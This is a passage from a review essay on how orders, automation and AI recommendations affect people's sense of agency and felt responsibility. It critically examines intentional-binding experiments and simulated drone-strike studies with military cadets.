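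This is a problem for the attention explanation of the flight-simulator results, because a heavier load should have made people miss more pulses and give shorter estimates. But it doesn't rule the explanation out, because participants were still remembering the letters while they reproduced the interval. If they missed pulses then, they would have made the reproduced interval too long. The two errors could cancel out or leave a difference in either direction.

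If the result holds up, it matters in practice, because software prompts an approver most often on the nights when she has the most to keep in mind, and Zanatto and colleagues found the largest effect of mental load in that combination. Their recommendation that systems alert people about two seconds before they need to act is harder to defend, because the experiment varied the delay between the key press and the tone, not the delay between the alert and the key press.

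### When people tell a computer what to do

In the experiments described so far, a machine takes over part of a person's task. People who use an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, more often tell it what they want and leave the rest to it. Didion and colleagues studied a very simple version of this kind of delegation in two online experiments.

The more useful of the two was a game, with 47 people in the analysis. Participants tried to collect points with a ghost-shaped character that could move left or right, gaining ten points on one side and losing ten on the other. In one condition, they pressed an arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and the character moved that way. In the other, they pressed the space bar, and the computer picked a direction at random and announced it before the character moved. The computer carried out the move in both conditions,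 but the conditions differed in who chose the direction.

When participants chose the direction and won points, they mostly rated themselves as the cause of the movement on a scale from 0 to 4. They almost never chose to lose points. When the computer chose the direction, they mostly said they had not caused the movement, whether they won or lost. However, their time estimates did not differ detectably between the two conditions.

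The estimates are also the basis for the claim that people felt agency over the computer's spoken response but not over the final movement. A difference between the two intervals weakens that claim. The interval before the spoken response began with the participant's key press, but the interval before the movement ran from the computer's voice to the character's first step. Participants did nothing at the start or end of that second interval, so weaker binding there is not surprising.

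The other weakness is statistical. Because people misjudge short and long intervals differently, Didion and her co-authors used a regression to remove the effect of interval length and analysed the errors that remained. These leftover errors average zero across all the trials in a regression, whatever people feel, so if one interval scores below zero, another has to score above it. The averages of −42 ms for the voice and 31 ms for the movement therefore show that binding was stronger for the voice, but not that it was present for the voice and absent for the movement. In the first experiment, the scores for the three intervals were negative, close to zero and positive, which is what this method would produce if binding merely declined from one interval to the next. The researchers say the uncorrected errors gave a similar pattern, but those errors have no baseline either.

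Experiments in which people act jointly with a computer have produced conflicting results. Didion and her co-authors report that Obhi and Hall (2011) found no intentional binding when people's partner was a computer, even though participants said they had caused the outcome when the experimenters told them so. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found no such gap between human and computer partners, and attributes binding mainly to how predictable the link between action and outcome is. On that view, a computer that responded reliably would preserve binding even if it made all the decisions.

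### Comparing the tasks

The main experiments differ in which part of the task the machine took over, and in how they measured the effect:

| Study | Task | Who decides | Who acts | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | Steer an aircraft away from traffic | Participant or software | Participant, software or both | Interval estimates and ratings | Longer estimates and lower ratings with each added step of automation |
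| Coyle and colleagues | Move a pointer to a target | Participant | Participant, with the computer's help | Interval estimates | Longer estimates with medium help than with mild help |
| Ueda and colleagues | Follow a moving bar with a joystick | Nobody, as the task sets the goal | Participant, with the computer's corrections | Ratings | Higher ratings at 33% automation, lower from 95% |
| Zanatto and colleagues (180 people) | Press a key to sound a tone | Participant, sometimes after an alert, or computer | Participant or computer | Reproduced intervals | Longer intervals with an alert, longest when the computer acted |
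| Didion and colleagues (game) | Tell a computer where to move a character | Participant or computer | Computer | Interval estimates and ratings | Lower ratings when the computer chose, no difference in estimates |

People's agency ratings fell in both experiments that collected them when the machine made the choice. Time estimates depended on who chose in the flight simulator but not in the game. In the experiments on orders, too, ratings fell every time but binding fell only sometimes. The game had more participants than the simulator (47 versus 13), but it offered only two directions, one of them obviously better, so people may not have felt they lost much when the machine chose.

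Automating the movement had less consistent effects. Coyle's participants judged the delay to be longer once the computer did a fair amount of the steering, whereas Ueda's participants still felt in control when the computer corrected nearly all of their errors. The difference may come from the measures rather than the tasks. Coyle and colleagues collected only time estimates and Ueda and colleagues only ratings, and these two kinds of measure often disagree in other studies.

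Better performance, by contrast, seems to strengthen the feeling of control, at least in ratings. Ueda's participants felt more control when moderate help made them more accurate, and the people sharing control of the robot felt more control when the task went well. This might also help explain why automation in the flight simulator only ever lowered ratings. The software there visibly did the participant's work, so a successful manoeuvre was obviously not the participant's achievement. None of these studies separated the three influences in a single experiment that used both measures, so the pattern is only a reasonable guess.

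None of the five experiments tested a suggestion in the ordinary sense. Even in the flight simulator, engaging the software's heading was closer to obeying a machine than taking its advice. An approver can reject a nomination, and that freedom might be enough to preserve her feeling of having decided, but it might do very little if she almost never uses it.

The tasks involved almost no harm either. The worst result in the flight simulator was a red message that the conflict remained, and in the game it was the loss of ten of the player's own points. In the other experiments, people heard a tone or watched a cursor drift off centre. Participants couldn't hurt anybody else, so they had no blame to avoid, which makes their lower ratings easier to believe. But we can't learn from these experiments what happens when people do have blame to avoid. Somebody who has approved a strike that killed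 a family has a strong reason to feel, or to say, that the software chose the target, but she may also be unable to think about anything except her own part.

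## Why would an order or a suggestion change the feeling?

People rated their own agency lower when a commander or a machine decided for them. But those experiments usually changed several things at once, so they don't show why. Psychologists have at least four explanations, which differ on whether the feeling should weaken, strengthen or stay the same when someone is free to reject a suggestion.

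### Four explanations

According to the theory behind the tickling experiments, an event feels self-caused when it matches what the brain predicted from the movement. This gives no obvious reason to expect orders to change the feeling. Agents in the shock experiments pressed the same keys and heard the same tones whether or not they were following orders, so they should have predicted the tones equally well. A suggestion shouldn't change the feeling either, unless it includes information about the outcome, which would help the person predict it and should increase their sense of agency.

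Another theory is that people feel more in control of a result when they found it easy to choose the action. *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which misleading cues or distracting symbols made it harder to select an action, and participants then felt less agency. If so, an order should usually strengthen the feeling, because choosing a key is easy when somebody has just named it. An order should weaken the feeling only when the person wants to disobey. A suggestion should strengthen it in someone who was already leaning that way and weaken it in someone who wasn't.

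People may also work out afterwards whether they caused something. In 1999, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed that people take themselves to be the cause when a thought comes before the act and fits the result, and no other cause stands out. A commander who gives an order is an obvious other cause, and so is software that draws a yellow box around a vehicle. But the user could have ignored the box, so she may give herself more credit than someone following an order would.

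The remaining explanation comes from social psychology. People are less likely to step in during an emergency when others present could do so instead, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. The sense of agency might also weaken when others are present, if people feel they share the act with anyone else who could have performed it.

| Explanation | Following an order | Accepting a suggestion one may refuse |
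|---|---|---|
| Match between prediction and outcome | No change | No change, or stronger if the suggestion helps predict the outcome |
| Ease of choosing | Stronger, unless the person objects to the order | Stronger if the person already agreed, weaker if not |
| Inference afterwards | Weaker | Weaker if the adviser's part is obvious |
| Sharing the act | Weaker if the commander could also act | Weaker if the adviser could also act |

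People rate their sense of agency lower when they follow orders, so accurate prediction and easy choice can't fully explain the feeling. Many researchers, including Toida, think people combine several cues. They are probably right, but a theory that allows four influences without specifying how much each one matters can fit almost any result.

Orders might also reduce the sense of agency by putting people in a position of low power. Caspar and colleagues suggest that this happens however briefly people are in that position, because orders from another volunteer also lengthened time estimates. Barlas and Obhi mention earlier work from their laboratory in which prompting people to feel powerless reduced binding. Software has no power over its user, so on this view a suggestion should not reduce her sense of agency, though her commander's deadline might.

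### A suggestion eases the choice and supplies it

An order or suggestion can make choosing easier but leave less freedom to choose, and these changes can have opposite effects on the feeling of control. Barlas and Obhi describe an experiment by Wenke and colleagues in which participants pressed one of two keys, sometimes freely and sometimes on a cue. Just before, the experimenters flashed a prime, a signal too brief to notice, that pointed to one of the keys. Participants felt more control over the outcome when the prime matched the key they pressed, and when 75% of the trials were free rather than 25%.

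A recommendation resembles the matching prime because it makes one option come to mind more readily. It also resembles the cue because somebody else has picked the option. Wenke's participants never noticed the primes, so they could not have attributed their choices to them, but an approver knows the software has made a recommendation.

Magic tricks show how much this awareness might matter. In a technique called forcing, the magician steers a spectator towards a particular card while seeming to offer a free choice. Toida cites experiments, including some by Pailhès and Kuhn, in which people steered this way still felt that they had chosen freely. He argues that feeling free in this way involves several beliefs that a person can hold separately: that I made the decision, that I could have chosen something else, and that nobody guided me.

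An approver might hold the first two beliefs but not the third. She knows about the yellow box, but she may not notice that the software put one vehicle at the top of a list or failed to mark another. She may therefore have the least chance to correct the influences that don't reduce her sense of agency.

### More keys to press

Barlas and Obhi varied only the number of keys people could choose from. Binding rose with the number of keys, though much of the rise came from the baselines. The statistical evidence is also weak. Among the 23 people analyzed, only the difference in overall binding between seven keys and one was significant, on a one-sided test. The difference was about 0.42 standard deviations, and the usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06. Participants did not rate their agency, so we don't know whether they felt freer with seven keys.

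If the result is real, it is hard to reconcile with the theory that easy choices strengthen agency, because choosing one key from seven should be harder than pressing the only key allowed. Barlas and Obhi suggest that possible actions compete in the brain, and that the chosen action is represented more strongly when it has more competitors. On their account, effort spent choosing increases agency, while in the experiments with misleading cues it reduces agency. Both might be true if effort increases agency when a person is weighing options and reduces it when something interferes with her choice. But all seven keys produced the same tone, so participants had nothing to weigh.

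In a later experiment, *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, Barlas and Kopp (2018) had people either press an arrow key the experimenters had specified or choose among two, three or four keys. An arrow then appeared on the screen, and at random it either matched the key or pointed elsewhere. They report that the amount of choice and the match independently affected intentional binding, which is hard to explain with a theory based only on prediction or only on choice.

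People also keep some freedom when someone else specifies the action, because they may still decide when to perform it. In *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency*, the researchers told participants which key to press on each trial. They argue that this need not prevent binding, because it is enough to hold the intended action in mind and choose when to perform it. A person approving a suggested target can also choose when to act, unless the target is about to drive away.

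### Another player who could act

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond self-serving bias*, asked whether people feel less agency when others are present or only excuse themselves afterwards. Participants took actions with more or less unpleasant results, and sometimes another person could have acted instead. They reported less agency when that person was present, even though it was always obvious who had caused the result. The feedback-related negativity, a brain response to bad outcomes, was also smaller in these cases.

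The 2018 study repeated this with a game in a brain scanner. A balloon inflated towards a pin, and participants could press a button to stop it. They lost up to 30 points for stopping it, generally fewer the longer they waited, and 80 to 99 points if it burst. On half of the trials, another player could also stop the balloon, and participants lost no points if that player stopped it first. Participants had met this player beforehand, but a computer program made the moves. After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 8.

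Beyer and her colleagues analysed only the trials on which the participant stopped the balloon. Among the 20 people analysed, ratings were 0.54 points lower when the other player could have acted (95% interval 0.12 to 0.95). A loss one standard deviation larger than usual lowered ratings by 0.58 points. The other player's presence did not have a bigger effect when losses were larger, which the researchers take as evidence that participants weren't just shifting blame for bad results.

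They propose that wondering what the other player will do makes it harder to choose, and that this difficulty lowers the sense of agency. This combines the theory of ease with the theory of sharing. The evidence for the link is weak. The precuneus, a brain region active when people think about other minds, was more active when the other player could act, and also when participants felt less control. But its activity did not account for the other player's effect on ratings (p = 0.4), though a test with 20 people could easily miss a real link. Participants who took longer to act felt more control, not less, but that may be only because they lost fewer points by waiting.

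The lower ratings could also be accurate. When a participant played alone, the balloon was certain to burst if she did nothing. With another player, the other person might have stopped it anyway, so her button press made less difference on average. The researchers regard her control as the same in both conditions because her button did the same thing in each, but she might reasonably have been thinking about what would have happened if she hadn't pressed it.

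### Robots, pumps and a smiling face

Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, replaced the other player with Cozmo, a small toy robot that could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. The 30 participants felt less control when the robot could have acted than when they played alone. In a second experiment, an air pump that could affect the balloon in the same way, but did not seem to act intentionally, did not lower ratings of control. In a third, a robot and a human partner lowered ratings by similar amounts.

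So a machine may need to look as if it is choosing before it reduces the sense of agency of the person next to it. A yellow box on a video is more like the pump, while an assistant that writes "I recommend" is more like the robot. But the pump and the robot were tested in separate experiments, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing the robot with the human.

*Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) studied an artificial partner without a robot's body. Participants worked online with "Bobby", a smiling emoji that the researchers introduced as a virtual partner. A circle grew on the screen, and participants tried to stop it as late as possible before it turned red. In the shared block, Bobby could also stop the circle, and did so on up to 30% of trials. The second experiment added a block in which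 Bobby only watched.

When a participant stopped the circle, a tone sounded, and the circle turned green about a second later. Participants then reproduced that interval by holding down a key and rated their control from 1 to 100. Le and colleagues divided the reproduced interval by the true one, so a lower score means more binding. They analysed 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second:

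| | Control rating, first | Control rating, second | Interval score, first | Interval score, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watching | not tested | 69.7 | not tested | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

People felt less in control when Bobby could act, by 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second, but their binding grew stronger, by 0.24 and 0.28 standard deviations. Bobby's mere presence did not detectably change either measure.

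Le and colleagues think the split arises because ratings reflect how people divide up responsibility, while binding reflects how many options they have. Someone playing alone has to act to avoid the worst result. With Bobby there, she can also leave it to him, so pressing the key becomes more of a choice. This fits Barlas and Obhi's result with the seven keys. It also fits the general prediction in *Social Agency as a continuum*, a review of agency in social settings, that more choice should raise agency there too.

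The evidence on binding is weaker than the evidence on ratings. The Bayes factor for the increase was 2.3 in the first experiment and reached 3, the usual threshold, only when the researchers combined both experiments. In the second experiment, the score with Bobby watching fell between the scores in the other two conditions and did not differ detectably from either. We therefore can't be confident that binding rose because Bobby could act.

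The ratings may also be flawed, because Bobby stepped in only once the circle had passed 80% of its full size and so took over some of the trials on which participants waited longest. In the remaining trials, participants had probably pressed earlier and lost more points, which could have lowered their ratings without any sharing of agency. The analyses adjusted for how often people acted but not for the points they lost. Beyer and her colleagues did adjust for losses and still found an effect.

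### Telling people what the machine will do

If a good match between prediction and outcome strengthens agency, users should feel more in control when they know what a machine will do next. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, using two experiments on supervising aircraft in which messages told participants what the system was about to do. They report that the messages improved participants' performance and acceptance of the system, and conclude that such messages could help maintain a strong sense of control.

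However, acceptance and performance are different from the sense of agency. A passenger may be happier with a driver who announces each turn without feeling that she is driving. Such previews did not change how much control people felt in the game they played with an obstacle-avoiding robot. Announcements may help people who only supervise more than people who are already steering, but nobody has compared the two groups in one experiment.

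*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* tested systems that help people make decisions. Participants reported a stronger sense of agency when the system gave them more information about its decision and when it reduced the mental effort of deciding. Both changes also came with more confidence and better performance, and participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. This is the best support for the idea that making a choice easier can strengthen agency, even when the help comes from a machine.

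But better performance alone may raise people's ratings of control. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, had participants steer a dot around obstacles to a target that kept switching unpredictably between white and blue. Whether they succeeded depended on the target's colour when the dot arrived, so successful and failed attempts felt almost identical up to that point. Participants still reported more control after a success. They also felt more control when the dot responded with less delay, and the two effects were independent.

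People who receive good advice succeed more often, and that success may raise their sense of agency, as it did for Oishi's participants, whether or not the decision felt more like their own. To rule this out, an experiment would need advice that makes choosing easier without improving the choices. Even if such advice raises an approver's sense of agency, that may not be desirable, especially if her actual control stays the same.

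### One highlighted vehicle

Suppose Captain Lind's screen shows a single highlighted vehicle and a recommendation to strike it with the gun battery. She can accept or reject it.

If her feeling depends on prediction, the recommendation should make no difference. She expects the vehicle to burn, and it burns, just as it would if she had spotted it herself. But it burns four minutes after she presses the key, and the experiments in this field use delays of a few seconds at most. It isn't clear that the brain's comparison of predicted and actual sensations applies after such a long delay.

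If ease of choosing matters most, she should feel more agency when she agrees with the label than she did on the night she found the launcher herself, and less when she has doubts but approves anyway. Rejecting the recommendation should feel least like her own act if that is the harder choice. Le and Caspar's result suggests the opposite, since some of their participants showed stronger binding when they refused an order than when they obeyed it.

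If she infers her part afterwards, her feeling could change a week later, when an investigation identifies the target. She might see the choice as her own if the target was a launcher, and as the software's mistake if it was a farm truck. An interviewer who asked her then could get a different answer from one who asked on the night.

If sharing the act is what matters, her sense of agency should depend on whether the software could fire without her. It can't, so it resembles Bobby when he was only watching, and she should feel no less agency than if she were working alone. If the system instead fired unless she stopped it within thirty seconds, it would resemble Bobby when he could act, and her ratings should fall. Her colleagues could also lower them if she knows that the next officer on duty will probably approve any target she passes over.

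None of these experiments involved a life-and-death choice or compared a choice people made themselves with the same choice adopted from advice they could refuse. Kong proposed that comparison, but it would not separate ease from inference unless the experimenters also varied how visible the advice was. They could steer some participants openly, by labelling an option as recommended, and others quietly, by listing the same option first. If ease matters, both groups should feel more agency than people who choose unaided, whereas if inference matters, the openly advised group should feel less. The experiment would need about 100 people, even if everyone took part in all the conditions, to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.28 standard deviations that Le and colleagues found.

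## What do soldiers feel when AI advises them on a simulated strike?

A series of experiments at Belgium's Royal Military Academy in Brussels comes closest to testing an officer in Captain Lind's position. Officer cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, sometimes with help from software they could ignore. Adriana Salatino, Arthur Prével, Emilie Caspar and Salvatore Lo Bue designed the task. Caspar also led most of the experiments on following orders, so the two lines of work share methods and some weaknesses.

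### A radar screen with one enemy

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues piloted the task with 31 cadets, 24 men and 7 women. All were in their third or fourth year and had studied the law of armed conflict. A laptop showed them a grid of 50 by 50 cells representing a radar display. A hundred light grey cells each represented ten allied soldiers. On about two thirds of the trials, one white cell represented an enemy.

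The cadet pressed one arrow key to attack or another to hold fire, then pressed again to confirm. If she held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. If she attacked, the enemy would die, but any allies within five cells of it might die too. The risk to them was 50% in the nearest ring of cells and fell by ten points with each ring, to 10% in the fifth.

A third of the trials had no enemy, and in another third the allies were all too far away to be hurt. The rest, which the researchers call moral trials, put 10, 20 or 30 allies inside the danger zone. With 20 allies in the second ring, for example, an attack would kill eight on average, so holding fire would lead to fewer deaths. Of the 15 combinations of ally numbers and risk, attacking led to fewer expected deaths in seven, holding fire did in another seven, and one was a tie.

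Cadets did one block of 45 trials with each of three levels of help:

- At the lowest level, they could click on the enemy to see the limits of the danger zone in blue.
- At the middle level, they also saw a 12-step scale, from yellow to red, showing the risk to allies.
- At the highest level, they saw the danger zone and a recommendation, "yes" or "no", for the choice with the lower expected losses. Nobody told them how the software worked this out.

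After a cadet confirmed her choice, the screen went black and a tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 ms later. She then estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 1000 ms. Cadets never learned how many people had died in the simulation, so their estimates concern the link between a key press and a tone, which is quite different from the link between a decision and the deaths it causes.

### Less responsibility, unchanged binding

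At the end of each block, cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). Their ratings fell as the software did more:

| Help from the software | Felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Danger zone | 84 | 94.1% |
| Danger zone and risk scale | 72 | 92.6% |
| Danger zone and recommendation | 59 | 95.8% |

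Ratings at both higher levels were significantly lower than at the lowest level (p = 0.006 and p < 0.001). The difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was not quite significant (p = 0.065).

These cadets still felt largely responsible. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, their ratings were about 92, 86 and 79. In the Brussels experiments, orders lowered agents' ratings by about 50 points on such a scale. So a recommendation lowered felt responsibility by about a quarter as much as an order did, although the tasks and questions differed.

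The level of help had no detectable effect on binding (p = 0.495). Kong predicted roughly this pattern for AI suggestions, with people feeling less like the author of the decision but keeping the same agency over its outcome. The pilot only weakly supports the second half of that prediction. Cadets pressed the same keys and heard the same tone at every level, so if binding mainly reflects timing and sensory cues, there was little reason to expect it to change. With only 31 people, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Salatino and colleagues suspect that the three levels were too similar to affect the implicit measure.

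The fall in ratings is clearer, but it has several possible explanations. Each cadet gave only three ratings, one after each block, and could easily have guessed that the researchers expected the ratings to differ. A student officer writing his master's thesis helped recruit the cadets, so some may have wanted to help a colleague get a result. The researchers also don't mention varying the order of the blocks. If every cadet went from the least help to the most, growing boredom could have produced the same decline.

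As with orders and automation, the cadets' responsibility ratings could also be accurate, since a cadet who does the sum herself contributes more than one who reads off the answer. The risk scale only did the arithmetic and recommended nothing, yet ratings fell by 12 points. In the experiments on decision aids that gave explanations, people reported a stronger sense of agency when they got more information. The cadets rated responsibility instead, and someone who understands a decision better might feel more in control of it while giving the software some of the credit.

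The recommendation had little effect on what cadets did. They made the choice with the lowest expected losses slightly more often with a recommendation than with the risk scale (p < 0.001), but not detectably more often than with the danger zone alone (p = 0.089). They had little room to improve, since they chose this way on 84% of the moral trials, averaged over all levels. The researchers conclude that the system's input changed the cadets' moral choices, which is a generous reading of these results.

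They also found no effect of the level of help on the proportion of attacks, and suggest this may be a sign that people facing moral dilemmas resist influence. But the software recommended attacking in about half of the moral trials, and cadets attacked in 54% of them overall, so a cadet who followed every recommendation would have attacked about as often as one who ignored them all.

### An aggressive adviser and a conservative one

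The main study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), again had cadets play drone operators facing enemies and a risk of collateral damage, but this time the AI adviser was not neutral. The cadets did one block without AI support, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI. The names suggest that the aggressive AI leaned towards attacking and the conservative one towards holding fire. If so, following the AI's advice would change how often a cadet attacked, whereas following the pilot's even-handed software could not.

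The advice influenced the cadets' decisions on the morally hard trials, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one. Since even the cautious AI lowered their ratings, it is less likely that they were only trying to avoid responsibility for attacks. But they may have felt guilty about holding fire too, because in the pilot it always led to five deaths when an enemy was present.

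In the main study, binding was stronger on the morally hard trials than on the others. In the pilot it was weaker, at 119 ms compared with 147 ms when there was no risk and 146 ms when there was no enemy. The researchers had predicted stronger binding on the moral trials both times, because a 2011 study by Moretto and colleagues had found it in moral situations.

A programming mistake in the pilot may explain the conflict. The researchers meant each kind of trial to have five tones at each of the three delays in every block, but the program shuffled the delays across all 45 trials, so one kind of trial could get more long delays than another. The researchers calculated binding by subtracting every estimate from 500 ms, the average delay, instead of from the delay the cadet had experienced. If the moral trials happened to include more 800 ms delays, cadets' longer estimates would have made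 their binding seem weaker.

The effect of this mistake depends on whether each cadet had a different random order. By a rough calculation, chance alone would typically make the average true delay on one cadet's moral trials differ by about 50 ms from the average on her no-risk trials. If every cadet had a different order, these differences would mostly cancel out across 31 people, leaving about 9 ms, which is too little to explain a gap of 28 ms. But MATLAB, which ran the task, produces the same "random" numbers each time it starts unless the programmer changes that setting. If every cadet had the same order, the differences would not cancel out, and the mistake could account for the whole gap. The scripts and data are public, so somebody could check.

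Salatino and colleagues offer two other explanations. Cadets may have distanced themselves from decisions that could kill allies, which would fit the finding that binding is weaker when people lose money. They also cite earlier evidence that young cadets have a weak sense of agency, but that can't explain differences between the three kinds of trial, because the same cadets did all of them.

The main study's result is probably the better guide, since the mistake is a specific reason to doubt the pilot's. Even so, stronger binding on hard trials doesn't necessarily mean more agency. Cadets in the pilot took 4.6 seconds to decide on a moral trial and 2.3 seconds when there was no risk, and the attention a hard decision takes could have shortened their time estimates.

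This disagreement is about how hard and easy decisions differ, with or without advice, so it matters less to the question of AI advice than it seems. Felt responsibility is the measure that fell with AI help in both studies.

### Four seconds to decide

Officers often have to decide quickly, and time pressure might make them rely more on advice. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 36 cadets and officers. The scenarios were more complex than the radar grid and could involve enemies, allies, civilians and infrastructure. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in some blocks and 4 seconds in others, with and without AI support. They went through the scenario before the AI gave its recommendation. After deciding, they saw an image of a good or bad outcome and rated how responsible they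 felt for the decision.

Felt responsibility averaged 69.1 with AI and 75.2 without it (p = 0.002), on the same scale from −100 to 100. It averaged 70.8 with a 4-second time limit and 73.3 with a 15-second limit (p = 0.01), and time pressure lowered the ratings mainly on the moral trials. The researchers did not report interval estimates, so the study provides no evidence about binding.

The 6-point gap between the AI and no-AI conditions is much smaller than the 25-point gap between the highest and lowest levels in the pilot. One reason may be that participants could form their own view before they saw the recommendation, whereas in the pilot the recommendation was part of the help they used to decide. Participants also gave a rating after every decision, which probably made their answers depend more on the particular scenario and less on a general impression of having had help. The images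 of outcomes could also have mattered. The paper does not compare ratings after good and bad outcomes, which might have shown whether people blamed the AI for the bad ones.

The lower ratings under time pressure don't show that people relied more on the AI, although the researchers suggest that they fit this idea. Someone with four seconds to judge a complicated situation has good reason to feel less responsible for the result, with or without a machine's advice. The only effect on decisions that the researchers report is that of the kind of scenario. People attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly didn't and 60% of the moral ones.

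The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* tested reliance on AI by making some of its suggestions obviously wrong. Cadets and officers again played drone operators, with or without AI and with more or less time. Participants were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it, and time pressure did not make this worse. They felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially when they were short of time. When the AI made a mistake, however, they seemed to "recalibrate" their sense of responsibility, which presumably means they felt somewhat more responsible again.

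If that holds up, people may hand over some responsibility to software only while they think it is working correctly. That would be reassuring when an approver notices the error. The participants who followed a wrong recommendation are more worrying, and it would be useful to know whether their ratings changed too.

These two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence for now, because their participants may have been partly or entirely the same people. Both tested cadets and officers in the same role, with the same two factors. The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* lists 15 moral scenarios, 15 that clearly called for an attack, and 15 that clearly didn't, and the time-pressure study used sets of the same sizes. Neither paper rules out an overlap in participants, and treating the two as independent would make the fall in responsibility look better established than it is.

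According to the supplement, five officers rated 128 situations and judged 55 of them morally demanding. Another five officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one would. These officers chose to attack 20% of the time. If the time-pressure study used the same scenarios, its participants attacked three times as often. Perhaps cadets are less cautious than experienced officers, or people press a key in a game more readily than they say "attack" to a researcher. In both cases, the participants' decisions may be a poor guide to what an experienced approver would do.

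### Does the advice change what people do?

An approver who would have made the same decision without the advice has given up little control over it. Researchers outside Belgium have tested how much advice changes decisions to kill, but they did not ask participants how responsible they felt. The effects they found range from very large to none.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found the largest effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight aerial images for 650 ms each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which kind it was. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

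Although the robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, the 135 in the first experiment changed their identification 58% of the time when it disagreed, and the 423 in the second did so 67% of the time. They almost never changed it when the robot agreed. Their initial identifications were right 72% of the time in the first experiment and 65% in the second, but accuracy dropped to 54% and 41% after the robot disagreed.

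These participants were university students and people recruited online, and the researchers did not rely on any military training. The participants were also poorly placed to resist the robot's advice, because they saw each image for less than a second, could not look at the marked version again, and never found out whose answer was right. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, so switching was not very strange for anyone who thought the robot was better at the task.

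In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed trainee officers in Australia filmed scenes in which a stranger carrying either a gun or something harmless approached a colleague. Participants moved a crosshair and clicked to shoot. Some clips had labels like those vision software produces, and the labels were sometimes wrong. By contrast with the previous findings, the labels had no significant effect on whether the 54 participants in the first round made the right decision. The researchers thought the clips might have been too clear, so they darkened and blurred them for a second round with 27 people, and again found no significant effect.

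The clearest mistakes involved an oddly shaped camera. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision when the person wore military clothing and carried a rifle, but only 32% when the same person carried the camera. Most participants shot the person with the camera. They had judged the object for themselves, and a correct label did not significantly reduce these mistakes.

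The results probably differ from Holbrook's because participants could check the AI's labels. The Australians watched a person for about 20 seconds and could compare the label with what they saw. Because half the labels were wrong, they soon noticed the software's errors, and many said they stopped trusting it after the first one. The experiments don't show how officers respond to software that is usually right, and no army would keep using software that was wrong half the time. The researchers also warn that the clips were repetitive and the enemy too obvious, and 27 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect in poor visibility.

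Lind is like the Australian trainees if she replays the video and can see a launcher on the back of the vehicle. If she is looking at a grey smudge with a label, she has little more to go on than Holbrook's participants did.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) examined a question of values, whereas both of the previous studies asked people to identify something, so an adviser could be right or wrong. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a human or a robot adviser. Then, in an imaginary war, they had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Later, the same adviser recommended protecting civilians, although more people would die in total.

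After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers, in nearly equal proportions whether the adviser was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and just over half of the 30 returned to their original answers. No group answered the question three times without advice, so some of these changes may have come from thinking again or from guessing what the researchers wanted. Still, if people treat a robot's moral advice much like a colleague's, an approver's response to AI may depend more on getting advice at all than on the adviser being a machine.

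### Evidence from outside the Belgian team

Nobody outside the Belgian team has repeated the drone-operator task with soldiers. The closest independent check is *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), from Saarland University and the University of Freiburg, in which 274 people supervised an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. There were six possible actions, but the AI blocked any it classified as unsafe, leaving some people with all six and others with four, two or one. In the final emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

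People with only one option felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ detectably from one another. People with one option also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash and that they had understood the situation. They were right to think they couldn't have prevented it. The others couldn't have either, but they had other buttons that might have looked as if they would work.

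This partly conflicts with the Belgian pilot, in which even a risk scale that left both choices open lowered the ratings. The difference in design could explain this. Each Belgian cadet worked with every level of help, so they could compare the levels and guess what the researchers were looking for, while each participant in the German study saw only one condition. If people notice a small loss of responsibility only when they have something to compare it with, or if the Belgian cadets were partly responding to what they thought the researchers wanted, the German design would show a fall only when the loss was large.

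The single-option condition resembles the approver's job when software presents one target. She can accept or reject it, just as participants could choose the remaining action or none. But rejecting everything couldn't save the drone, and participants did it in fewer than 2% of their decisions. When Lind rejects a target, the gun battery doesn't fire, so one nominated target may leave her more choice than participants had with one available button.

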